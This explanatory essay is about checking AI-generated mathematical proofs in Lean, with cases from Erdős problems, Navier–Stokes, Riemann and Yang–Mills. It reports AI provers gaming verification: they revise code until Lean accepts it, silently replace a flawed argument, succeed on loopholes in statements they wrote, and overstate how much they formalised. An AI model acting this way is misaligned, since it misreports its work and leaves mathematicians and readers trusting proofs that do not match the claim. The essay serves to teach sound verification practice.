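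This can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. In 1948, Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions 1/x, 1/y and 1/z, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The conjecture resisted proof for decades. Here is what looks like a statement of it in Lean:

```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (h : 2 ≤ n) :
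    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

A schoolchild could prove this version. Every number in it is a whole number, so every division drops its remainder, and three cases are enough:

- If n is 2, the left side is 2, and x = 1, y = 1, z = 2 gives 1 + 1 + 0.
- If n is 3 or 4, the left side is 1, and x = 1, y = 2, z = 2 gives 1 + 0 + 0.
- If n is 5 or more, the left side is 0, and x = y = z = 2 gives 0 + 0 + 0.

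Every kernel would accept the proof, and its axiom list would look normal. Replacing `4` with `(4 : ℚ)` makes Lean use fractions and turns the statement into the real conjecture.

Definitions can go wrong in a similar way. Bastounis and colleagues define n as the smallest whole number for which x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers. No such number exists, because x = n, y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so n becomes 0 without warning. Lean then accepts a theorem about r = 1/(n + 1), even though the original text fails to define r.

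### A famous name on a different statement

Lean does not check whether a theorem's name matches its statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have a proof, points out that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. A proof of that statement may have nothing to do with the real Riemann Hypothesis.

The guide also distinguishes stating something from proving it. Lean accepts the following line without an error:

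```
def TwoPlusTwoIsFive : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
```

The line names the statement that 2 + 2 = 5 but doesn't prove it. An author can also replace Lean's definition of the whole numbers or addition, so that a line looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else.

A famous problem can also have several parts, or an official version that differs from what an announcement suggests. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins modern physics. Existence is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. After the Lean code came out, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only "weak existence", which roughly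 means that some limiting object exists, with little information about its properties. The official problem explicitly excludes weak existence without a proof of such properties.

Woit is one critic, and he is scathing about the whole announcement. But a specialist can test his objection by comparing the Lean statement with the official text, without following the 1,147-page proof. If he is right, the Lean proof could be valid and still not solve the existence part of the prize problem.

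### When the original wording is wrong

In Erdős problem 728, the fault was in the ordinary-language version. The problem concerns factorials (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) and asks whether a! × b! can divide n! × (a + b − n)! when a + b exceeds n by more than a certain multiple of log n.

The problem has a trivial answer unless its wording keeps a and b below n. If a equals n, then a + b − n equals b, so the products a! × b! and n! × (a + b − n)! are identical and one divides the other. With n = 10, a = 10 and b = 7, both are 10! × 7!. A Lean proof based on this trick could have matched the wording without answering the question Erdős presumably had in mind, so people had to correct the wording before a proof would be meaningful. The version that Barreto's AI tools proved in January 2026 keeps both a and b well below n.

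Deciding what Erdős meant takes knowledge of the subject and its history. In February, a member of Lean Zulip (2026), the Lean community's chat forum, quoted a research paper on using AI to solve problems from a database. According to the quote, many of the statements are open-ended or easy to misread, so an expert still has to judge whether a formal proof addresses the intended meaning.

That month, Tao made a similar point about ten research problems that a group of mathematicians had set as a public challenge for AI systems. He expected many claimed solutions, some trustworthy and some dubious. He wrote that a Lean proof can give "extremely high confidence" when Lean is used correctly. But he warned that a supposed "Lean certificate" may be unsatisfactory or even worthless if an AI system wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert.

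Tao gave two main reasons. The first is that the proof might use extra axioms or malicious code, which a non-expert can partly guard against with the axiom list and comparator. The second is that the formal statement might contain a subtle error that lets the prover succeed on a technicality, as in `erdos_straus` above. He considered this a particular risk when an AI system also wrote the statement. He also recommended the guidance that the Erdős problems site wrote after several months of dealing with AI-generated proofs. Much of that guidance applies to other problems.

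### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Another Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow that obeys them can break down, with the speed becoming infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that this can happen. It released a paper and a Lean version together. According to an OpenAI timeline that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the agents took about 88 hours to find the solution, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean.

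The paper is 166 pages long and very hard to read. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The Lean version mattered because it gave people a reason to believe the result before anyone had understood the paper.

Whether the formal statement matches the Navier–Stokes problem depends on which version of the problem is meant. The equations can include an external force, such as gravity. Most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without one, but option C of the official statement from 2000 allows a force, as Joseph Howlett explained in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. OpenAI's proof uses a specially constructed force. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations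 in Lean* (2026), from a separate project, lists OpenAI's Lean theorem as one about breakdown with an external force.

Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the most important problem was not. Three other mathematicians have since posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. A non-expert who read that AI had solved "the Navier–Stokes problem" could easily have thought it had solved the version without a force.

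In a separate dispute over the proof, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen published their finding on 6 October that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the paper. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the discrepancy.

One of their two main examples is Lemma 8.6. It concerns an equation Nφ = F, where F is known, φ is unknown and Nφ is the rate at which φ changes in one fixed direction. The lemma limits how large φ and its derivatives can be. To control the first m derivatives of φ, the paper uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5.

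The Lean theorem is weaker because the extra derivative can be much larger than the others. For example, the fourth derivative of sin(1000x)/1000⁴ never exceeds 1, but the fifth reaches 1,000, so a bound that depends on the fifth derivative may be about a thousand times looser.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both arguments break F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and need the sizes of the resulting waves in φ to have a finite sum. Controlling four extra derivatives of F makes its waves shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴. Solving the equation loses one power, leaving 1/(1 + |k|)³, which still has a finite sum. The Lean proof uses a fourth-power bound for the waves in φ, so it has to control five extra derivatives of F.

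The other example is a bound on a pressure term, which the paper uses to prove that two solutions have the same velocity. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and its proof avoids a theorem the paper cites. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

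The team also asked GPT-6 Astra about both passages. It described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes, although the team had already told it where to look and what they suspected. It named particular lines, which the team could then compare by hand.

OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova, and told Hindustan Times that its models might have produced two different proofs. That is plausible because an AI system translating a proof into Lean usually revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't check whether the result still resembles the original.

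Bastounis and colleagues give an example of how this can hide a mistake. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and this product is −1. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. An author who checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would have concluded that the original proof was right.

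The discrepancy gives no reason to doubt the theorem, which rests on the Lean file and not on the prose, as with Problem 1196. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times. But the Lean file is no longer a good reason to trust every step of the 166-page paper. The team does not claim the paper is wrong, and Lemma 8.6 may well hold with four extra derivatives. A mathematician who wants to use the lemma in other work still needs someone to check the written proof.

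OpenAI described the Lean files as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, which can be read two ways. The description would fit even if the Lean proof of the main theorem differed from the paper's, but a reader could reasonably count Lemma 8.6 as one of the results.

The case also complicates a proposal by Emily Riehl, which mathematicians debated in Lean Zulip's *Discussion* (2025). Riehl wanted AI-generated mathematical text to come with a formal proof, a deliberately higher standard than for human authors. Timothy Chow, another participant, thought she wanted to stop large amounts of convincing but incorrect mathematics from overwhelming the people who check it. A Lean proof of only the main theorem wouldn't achieve this, because the text could still contain false lemmas that others might reuse. Authors would have to formalise the lemmas too, and someone would have to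 compare each formal statement with the text.

### How often AI translations change the meaning

In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations in 500,000 lines of code. The project tried to check that the translations were faithful, but other AI systems did most of the checking.

Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. According to Meta's paper, the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error and put the accurate share at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry material, where the system had apparently proved about 60% of the book. He found that its successes were exactly the results Mathlib already contained.

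These counts come from individual readers in a forum discussion, not a controlled study, and they don't give an error rate for all 26 books or for newer models. If McCarthy's count is right, the share of statements that an AI system reports as formalised can be far larger than the share that match the book's meaning, and a second AI system can miss many of the mismatches.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system could ever translate claims into formal statements correctly every time. Translating their example about the smallest n faithfully requires determining whether n exists, and they show that no program can do this for every text of that kind. The problem is even harder than the halting problem (determining whether a given program will ever stop), which no program can solve in general.

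This result rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly, but it doesn't prevent a person or an AI system from translating a particular theorem correctly. Similarly, the halting problem is undecidable in general, but people can still see that a particular two-line program stops.

### Making the comparison smaller

A non-expert who can't read Lean may ask an AI model whether the formal statement matches the claim. A "yes" is one more AI opinion, so the trust problem returns, but usually in a smaller form because there is much less to check. Bastounis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. The theorem itself fits on two:

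```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ,
  a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Here `∀` means "for all", `→` means "implies" and `^` marks a power. Knowing this, most people could compare the two lines with the usual wording. Research theorems are rarely so simple, because they use technical terms whose formal definitions must also match their usual meanings. Those definitions may run to many pages.

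The user can ask the model for values that satisfy the Lean statement but not the original claim, which is easier to test than asking whether `erdos_straus` is correct. If the model answers n = 5 and x = y = z = 2, the user can check by arithmetic that these values fail the original claim, because 4/5 isn't 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2. The user can also type `#eval 4 / 5` into Lean and see it print 0. If the model reports that no such values exist, the user has only an unverified answer.

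Another option is to have a model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary words without seeing the original claim. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody then has to check the new translation. This is a serious obstacle for a long proof but may be manageable for a short statement. Removing revealing names first would help, since a model that sees `erdos_straus` might repeat the famous conjecture instead of translating the code.

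A formal statement that other people vetted beforehand is much better. Mathlib includes formal statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis, and its maintainers have checked that they are correct translations. If a theorem isn't stated in Mathlib, the Lean community considers verification incomplete until a Lean expert confirms that the formal statement matches the theorem. Fixing the statement in advance also prevents the prover from adjusting it to suit the proof, though the prover can still exploit a loophole that the vetters missed, like the one in the wording of problem 728.

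Comparator confirms that a proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate file, so once someone has vetted that statement, nobody has to search millions of lines for a redefined plus sign. But it can only compare Lean code with other Lean code, not with a claim in ordinary language. If the AI prover also wrote the separate file and put the flawed `erdos_straus` in it, comparator would approve the trivial proof. So a non-expert who hears that a proof passed comparator should ask who wrote the statement file, and whether they wrote it before the proof existed.

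Definitions need a different test, deriving consequences that mathematicians already know. Suppose a formal definition of "prime" mistakenly included 9. Any attempt to prove that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors would then fail, because 9 divides 3 × 3 but doesn't divide 3. Many of Mathlib's definitions have passed a large number of such tests, because later theorems depend on them. A definition that an AI system wrote for a single proof hasn't had this testing.

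AI systems can help build a list of known consequences for testing a formal definition. They can write proofs of those consequences for the kernel to check, so the user doesn't have to trust the system's opinion. Someone who knows the subject still has to choose the consequences and confirm that each one is stated correctly. Even a long list can miss a mismatch. For example, a definition of "prime" that wrongly included one enormous number would pass every test on small cases.

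## An order of checks, tried on the claims of late 2026

A non-expert who hears that Lean has accepted a proof needs to know what else to ask. In December 2025, Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, told other Lean users that they had no good answer for outsiders. They hadn't agreed what counts as "correct" when the author of a proof, human or machine, may be getting round the checker. Another user pointed him to a list he hadn't known about, the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, which asks five questions:

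1. Is the code in a proper Lean project, and not just a loose file?
2. Does the project build without errors?
3. Does the build include the file that contains the main theorem?
4. Does the axiom list contain only Lean's three standard axioms, or fewer?
5. Does the theorem match the claim?

The question about a project matters because a loose file can work on one computer and fail on another, because Lean has a new release every month and Mathlib changes many times a day. A project records the exact versions it needs, so other people can repeat the build.

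On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard published four criteria of his own. In Xataka's paraphrase, they are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

*Did you prove it?* is best at catching honest mistakes. Its axiom question would have exposed some faulty proofs in a 2025 paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI prover. Because of a bug in an old version of Lean, a failed search command could leave a `sorry` in the proof without warning. But code that runs during the build can tamper with the results of such checks. In 2023, according to the discussion that Rute started, the Lean user Jannis Limperg built a proof of False that the axiom list didn't reveal. Buzzard's last question covers such tricks, so it matters more for proofs by AI systems. Timothy Chow pointed out in the same discussion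 that a model needn't be malicious to be good at "smooth talking" and at exploiting subtle bugs.

Neither list helps with a proof that has no Lean file, which is what most chatbot users have.

### From the prover's word to named readers

The table combines both lists with the checks from earlier sections. An exported proof (sixth row) is a plain file containing the proof objects but not the programs that helped build them.

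| Check | What it can rule out | Skill and computing | What the non-expert still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prover's own claim | Nothing | None | The prover |
| A second AI checker | Some errors, most usefully those that arithmetic can confirm | A subscription and a few minutes | That the checker doesn't miss the prover's errors |
| A build on someone else's computer | Code that nobody ever ran, missing files, wrong versions | Installing Lean and following instructions, with a server for huge proofs | The statement, the axioms, the kernel and the code that runs during the build |
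| The axiom list | Leftover placeholders and extra axioms | One command and a comparison with three names | The statement, the kernel and the code that runs during the build |
| A vetted statement, compared by a program | A different theorem under a famous name | An expert to vet the statement, then a few commands | The people who vetted it, and the kernel |
| Several kernels on an exported proof | A bug in one kernel, and tampering during the build | A few commands, and a powerful machine for huge proofs | The logic, the hardware, and that the kernels don't share a bug |
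| Named experts who have read the argument | Errors in the prose, and misunderstandings about what it proves | Days or weeks of a specialist's time | The experts' competence, care and honesty |

The easy checks come early, so a non-expert can stop at the first failure. If the project doesn't build, there is no need to find an expert. The false Collatz proof of 2025 failed at this step.

But passing one check can't make up for skipping another. Buzzard puts checking the statement first. The table puts that check later only because it takes an expert, whereas anyone can ask a stranger to run a build.

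According to Lean's reference manual, the mark that appears beside an accepted theorem in an editor guards against unfinished proofs and accidental bugs in the tools that write them. The mark is meaningful only if the formal statement matches the claim and the imported libraries were written honestly. When a file comes from an AI prover, a screenshot of the mark is therefore no better evidence than a successful build.

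Expert readers are at the bottom of the table because they can explain a proof as well as approve it, not because their approval is always the best evidence. Specialists accepted the unit distance proof by reading it, which can be enough for a short argument. For a very long proof, acceptance by the kernels may be much stronger evidence than any reader could provide.

Chow also distinguished a Lean proof of a well-known conjecture from a Lean proof of a lemma in a preprint, though the two look alike to an outsider. He thought the lemma was considerably harder to deal with, even if the author is cooperative, because a referee has to work out whether the Lean theorem is the one in the text. A famous conjecture can have a standard formal statement that many people have already examined. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer imagined a website with a single text box, where anyone could paste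 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and get either congratulations or the first error. He thought people had already scrutinised Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis thoroughly, and within a year somebody needed that statement.

### Seventeen million lines without a comment

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and the other negative even numbers. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the remaining zeros have real part 1/2. If this is true, the count of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

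Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean files on 20 November 2026. He wrote in the note that he believed he had found a proof with Claude and that they had formalised it "without assumptions" (quoted at length in thezvi, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The release had about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). Alpöge also drafted a prose version with Claude, which ran to more than 250,000 pages and which he chose not to publish. Mint (2026) reports in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* that he admitted presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

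A non-expert would have had little reason to believe this without the files. The author couldn't explain all of the argument, nobody could read it, and the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though Alpöge denied that the timing was cynical. Because the files were public, nobody had to rely on his word about the mathematics.

### The joint statement, criterion by criterion

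A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof and went through Buzzard's criteria one by one.

The statement is the vetted one from Mathlib, so Alpöge didn't write it. It is short enough to print:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
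```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because Lean has to give the zeta function some value there, although it has none in ordinary mathematics. The error in the fake Erdős–Straus statement doesn't occur here, because `s.re` is a real number and so `1 / 2` means a half, not 0.

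A reader can follow that much and still not know whether Mathlib defines `riemannZeta` correctly, but Robin's inequality provides an indirect test. It is the claim that, for every whole number n above 5040, the divisors of n add up to less than about 1.781 × n × log(log n). The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. Mathematicians know that the inequality is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is. Maier reports that somebody combined Alpöge's proof with an existing Lean formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, and that the result passed a full run of comparator. If a faulty definition had made Mathlib's hypothesis too weak, this derivation would very probably have failed. Someone who distrusts the definition of the zeta function can compare the inequality with a textbook instead.

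The communities reported that dozens of people had compiled the library without errors. All of them got the same export file, so everyone who later ran a check was checking the same proof.

To check that the code proves the right statement, volunteers stated the hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and a function of the checker con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches the statement in that file.

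The last criterion is that the proof doesn't exploit a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities listed Lean's official kernel, con-leche, another checker called con-ron, and several checkers that outsiders wrote in other programming languages. Unlike the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. All these checks used the exported proof, which contains no programs that could interfere with them.

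### The checks by Rubinstein and Sutherland

A joint statement is still a certificate, and people who develop Lean have an interest in Lean's success. Two mathematicians published enough detail for outsiders to see the basis for such a verdict. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a check on servers at the University of Waterloo. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log, which Maier and HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises.

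| Check | Rubinstein | Sutherland |
|---|---|---|
| Build | All 175,187 files, no errors | All 175,187 files, no errors |
| Axioms | The three standard ones | The three standard ones |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepted all | Accepted all |
| nanoda | Accepted 1,484,729 declarations | Accepted the proof in 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche | – | Accepted the proof in 3 min 15 s |
| lean4lean | – | Accepted all files, five of them after a rerun |

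The five reruns were needed because lean4lean had reached a limit on computing steps, and raising the limit solved the problem. Both men checked the same five theorems, namely the Riemann hypothesis and four versions of a generalisation to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The proof doesn't deal with the much larger families of functions that the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" often covers.

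According to Maier, volunteers also compared the proof's copy of Mathlib with the official one and found them identical, byte for byte. A doctored copy could have contained an easier statement under the same name. A second build, on a system cut off from the network, produced the same export as the original. Some of Alpöge's code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. This is allowed, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, so results from other kernels matter more here than usual.

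The logs also show a small gap in the joint statement. The communities counted the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof by 21 November. But Maier writes that on the morning of 22 November, the official kernel's runs over the full export hadn't reached a verdict, and neither had the kernel stages of the main comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) also reports that Sutherland's log that day listed the standard kernel's recheck of the export as unfinished. Someone else may have completed the run earlier, or the communities may have meant the file-by-file check, which was complete. This hardly seems a reason for doubt, since other kernels had already accepted the export, but someone who read only the statement wouldn't have known that any checks were still running.

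Within days, on 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a second Lean proof of the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein built its 794 files and ran comparator in its strictest mode. After five hours, comparator had confirmed the five statements and six kernels had accepted the proof. His servers don't allow the isolation that comparator normally uses, but Sutherland's isolated runs on two machines gave the same result. Any doubt about unfinished runs on the original 17 million lines therefore matters much less for the theorem.

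### What an outsider can repeat

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the discovery. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the published documents give no procedure that a member of the public could follow with a Claude subscription. This doesn't weaken the evidence for the theorem, just as the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 are correct no matter how somebody found them.

The checks are repeatable, though not equally easily. Building all 175,187 files calls for something like the university servers that Rubinstein used, and Xataka reports that the nanoda run took 80 threads, far more than most home computers have. There are two ways to avoid the large build:

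- Sutherland's page offers the exported proof for download, so a person can give it directly to a checker. It doesn't matter whether the file really came from Alpöge. If the checker accepts it as a proof of Mathlib's statement from the three standard axioms, the theorem is proved.
- The short version is small enough for many more people to build, and Rubinstein's page says which checks to run.

Both checks take some confidence with a command line but no number theory. A non-expert without that confidence has to rely on the people who ran the checks. This is much better than relying on one company's announcement, because many people at different institutions ran them and published their output.

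The choice of kernel also matters, because a checker that does poorly on test proofs adds little assurance. Lean's public arena lists checkers written in Java, Fortran and COBOL, and shows how each does on a set of them.

### AI tools among the checkers

Rubinstein ran his check with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a Claude model helped to find the proof and a Claude tool helped to test it. This would have been the regress again if the tool had simply read the files and reported that they were correct.

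But Claude Code's job was to run other programs. The same version of nanoda should give the same answer on the same file, no matter who or what runs it. If Claude Code had invented a result or checked the wrong files, its output would have conflicted with the results of Sutherland and the many other people who built the library. Rubinstein published his scripts and a dated log that includes the problems he met. He also links to a separate rebuild and nanoda check by Elliot Arledge.

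A faulty script could still mislead everyone who reused it, for instance by always printing "passed". A user can test for this by putting a `sorry` in one of the files and running the script again. If the script still reports success, its earlier report can't be trusted. No equivalent test can settle whether an AI checker's opinion of a prose proof is reliable, because the checker might notice a planted error and miss a real one.

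Rubinstein has also written a guide to the proof with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. Rerunning a program can't show that the guide's explanations are correct, so readers have to judge them as they would any other mathematical text.

### What was still missing in late November

The guide shows how far people were from understanding the proof. Its second version, from 22 November, is 265 pages long and is labeled a working draft. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a sum over powers of primes, and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses. It proves none of them outright and refers readers to the Lean files for the rest.

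The theorem therefore rests on the Lean code. The guide is an attempt to explain why the theorem is true, but it does not prove it. Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from beginning to end. Alpöge expected that the argument could be greatly simplified, and planned a proper write-up and talks. This proof had passed every check on the list except the last, which is that expert readers have followed the argument.

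The Clay Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians before it will consider paying the prize. Any proof, however good, would still have been listed as unsolved two days after its announcement, so a non-expert can't infer from the label that the institute doubts this one. The waiting period gives people time to find mistakes, which was essential when human reading was the only check. For this proof, it may be more useful for working out what the new ideas are and who should get credit for them.

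### OpenAI's October manuscripts

The 419 October results without a Lean proof are near the top of the table. For these, a non-expert has the prover's claim and perhaps an AI checker's approval, but no Lean code to build or axiom list to read.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study before the release. The company put the results in a public repository, with rules for revising and citing the papers. These arrangements are sensible because specialists can find errors and the company can correct them openly, as it did when it withdrew three papers. But they don't make an individual paper more likely to be right when it first appears.

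Those three failed because of a single error. A Lean proof that depends only on Mathlib and the standard axioms must include everything else it uses, so it can't rely on an unchecked result in another manuscript.

The 300 results with Lean proofs are much better supported, but most presumably fall into what Chow called the harder situation, because Mathlib is unlikely to have a vetted statement of an obscure problem. Before relying on one of these results, a non-expert should ask who wrote the formal statement and whether a specialist has read it.

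Some of the 419 may move down the table soon. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that a startup's AI agents have turned the Stacks Project, a human-written reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. If agents can do that, formalising a manuscript may become routine, though people will still have to vet the statements.

### The Yang–Mills proof

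On 26 October, OpenAI announced its proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, but it didn't publish the argument. It gave the material to a committee of five physicists, who said publicly that they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and statements agreed with the usual ones, and whether the formal version matched the prose.

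After the Navier–Stokes mismatch, those were the right things to check, but outsiders couldn't check anything. For two weeks they had only the developer's word and the names of five respected people who hadn't yet endorsed the claim. A non-expert could easily have mistaken those people's involvement for approval.

On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee published about a million lines of Lean but withheld the prose proof, which its members did "not claim to fully understand". Outsiders could now build the code, list its axioms and run the kernels themselves.

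The formal statement remained the difficult part. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines in Mathlib, and experts had agreed on them before the proof existed, but for Yang–Mills theory people had to settle what the formal theorem should be when they already had the proof. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues disclosed that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed. Even if the committee's later verdict is correct, OpenAI's October announcement was a premature certificate, because no one had yet established that the formal theorem was strong enough.

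Peter Woit thinks the proof still doesn't solve the existence part of the prize problem. He bases his objection about "weak existence" in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* on the official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten. Jaffe is on the committee that approved the result, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" in comments to Mint. Their opinion of what the problem requires deserves a lot of weight. But OpenAI set up the committee, according to Mint, and Woit quotes a sentence from the description that anyone can look up. No kernel can resolve this disagreement. The best advice for a non-expert is probably Hardwig's, to suspend belief about whether the proof solves the existence part while accepting that Lean has checked something substantial.

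The committee released all its remaining material on 25 November, after much criticism. Douglas and colleagues marked each item as unassessed and stressed that releasing it was not an endorsement. They still think a short, fixed delay is valuable, because people then receive the material with an account of what it establishes. Woit replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a month of secrecy had left misleading claims unchallenged.

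The Riemann hypothesis case is a reason not to withhold Lean files. Volunteers ran most of the checks within two days of the release. The committee could have vetted the Yang–Mills statement just as carefully while outsiders ran the build and the kernels. Non-experts could have learned from a clear label that the statement was still under review.

In the same announcement, OpenAI also claimed existence proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and for "completions of the Standard Model", the main theory of particle physics. Woit calls the committee's assessments of that material highly incomplete. He also objects that the supposed completion has no Higgs field, which is essential to the Standard Model. On 10 November the committee had approved only the proof about pure Yang–Mills theory, though a person following the news that month might reasonably have thought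 the approval covered the whole announcement.
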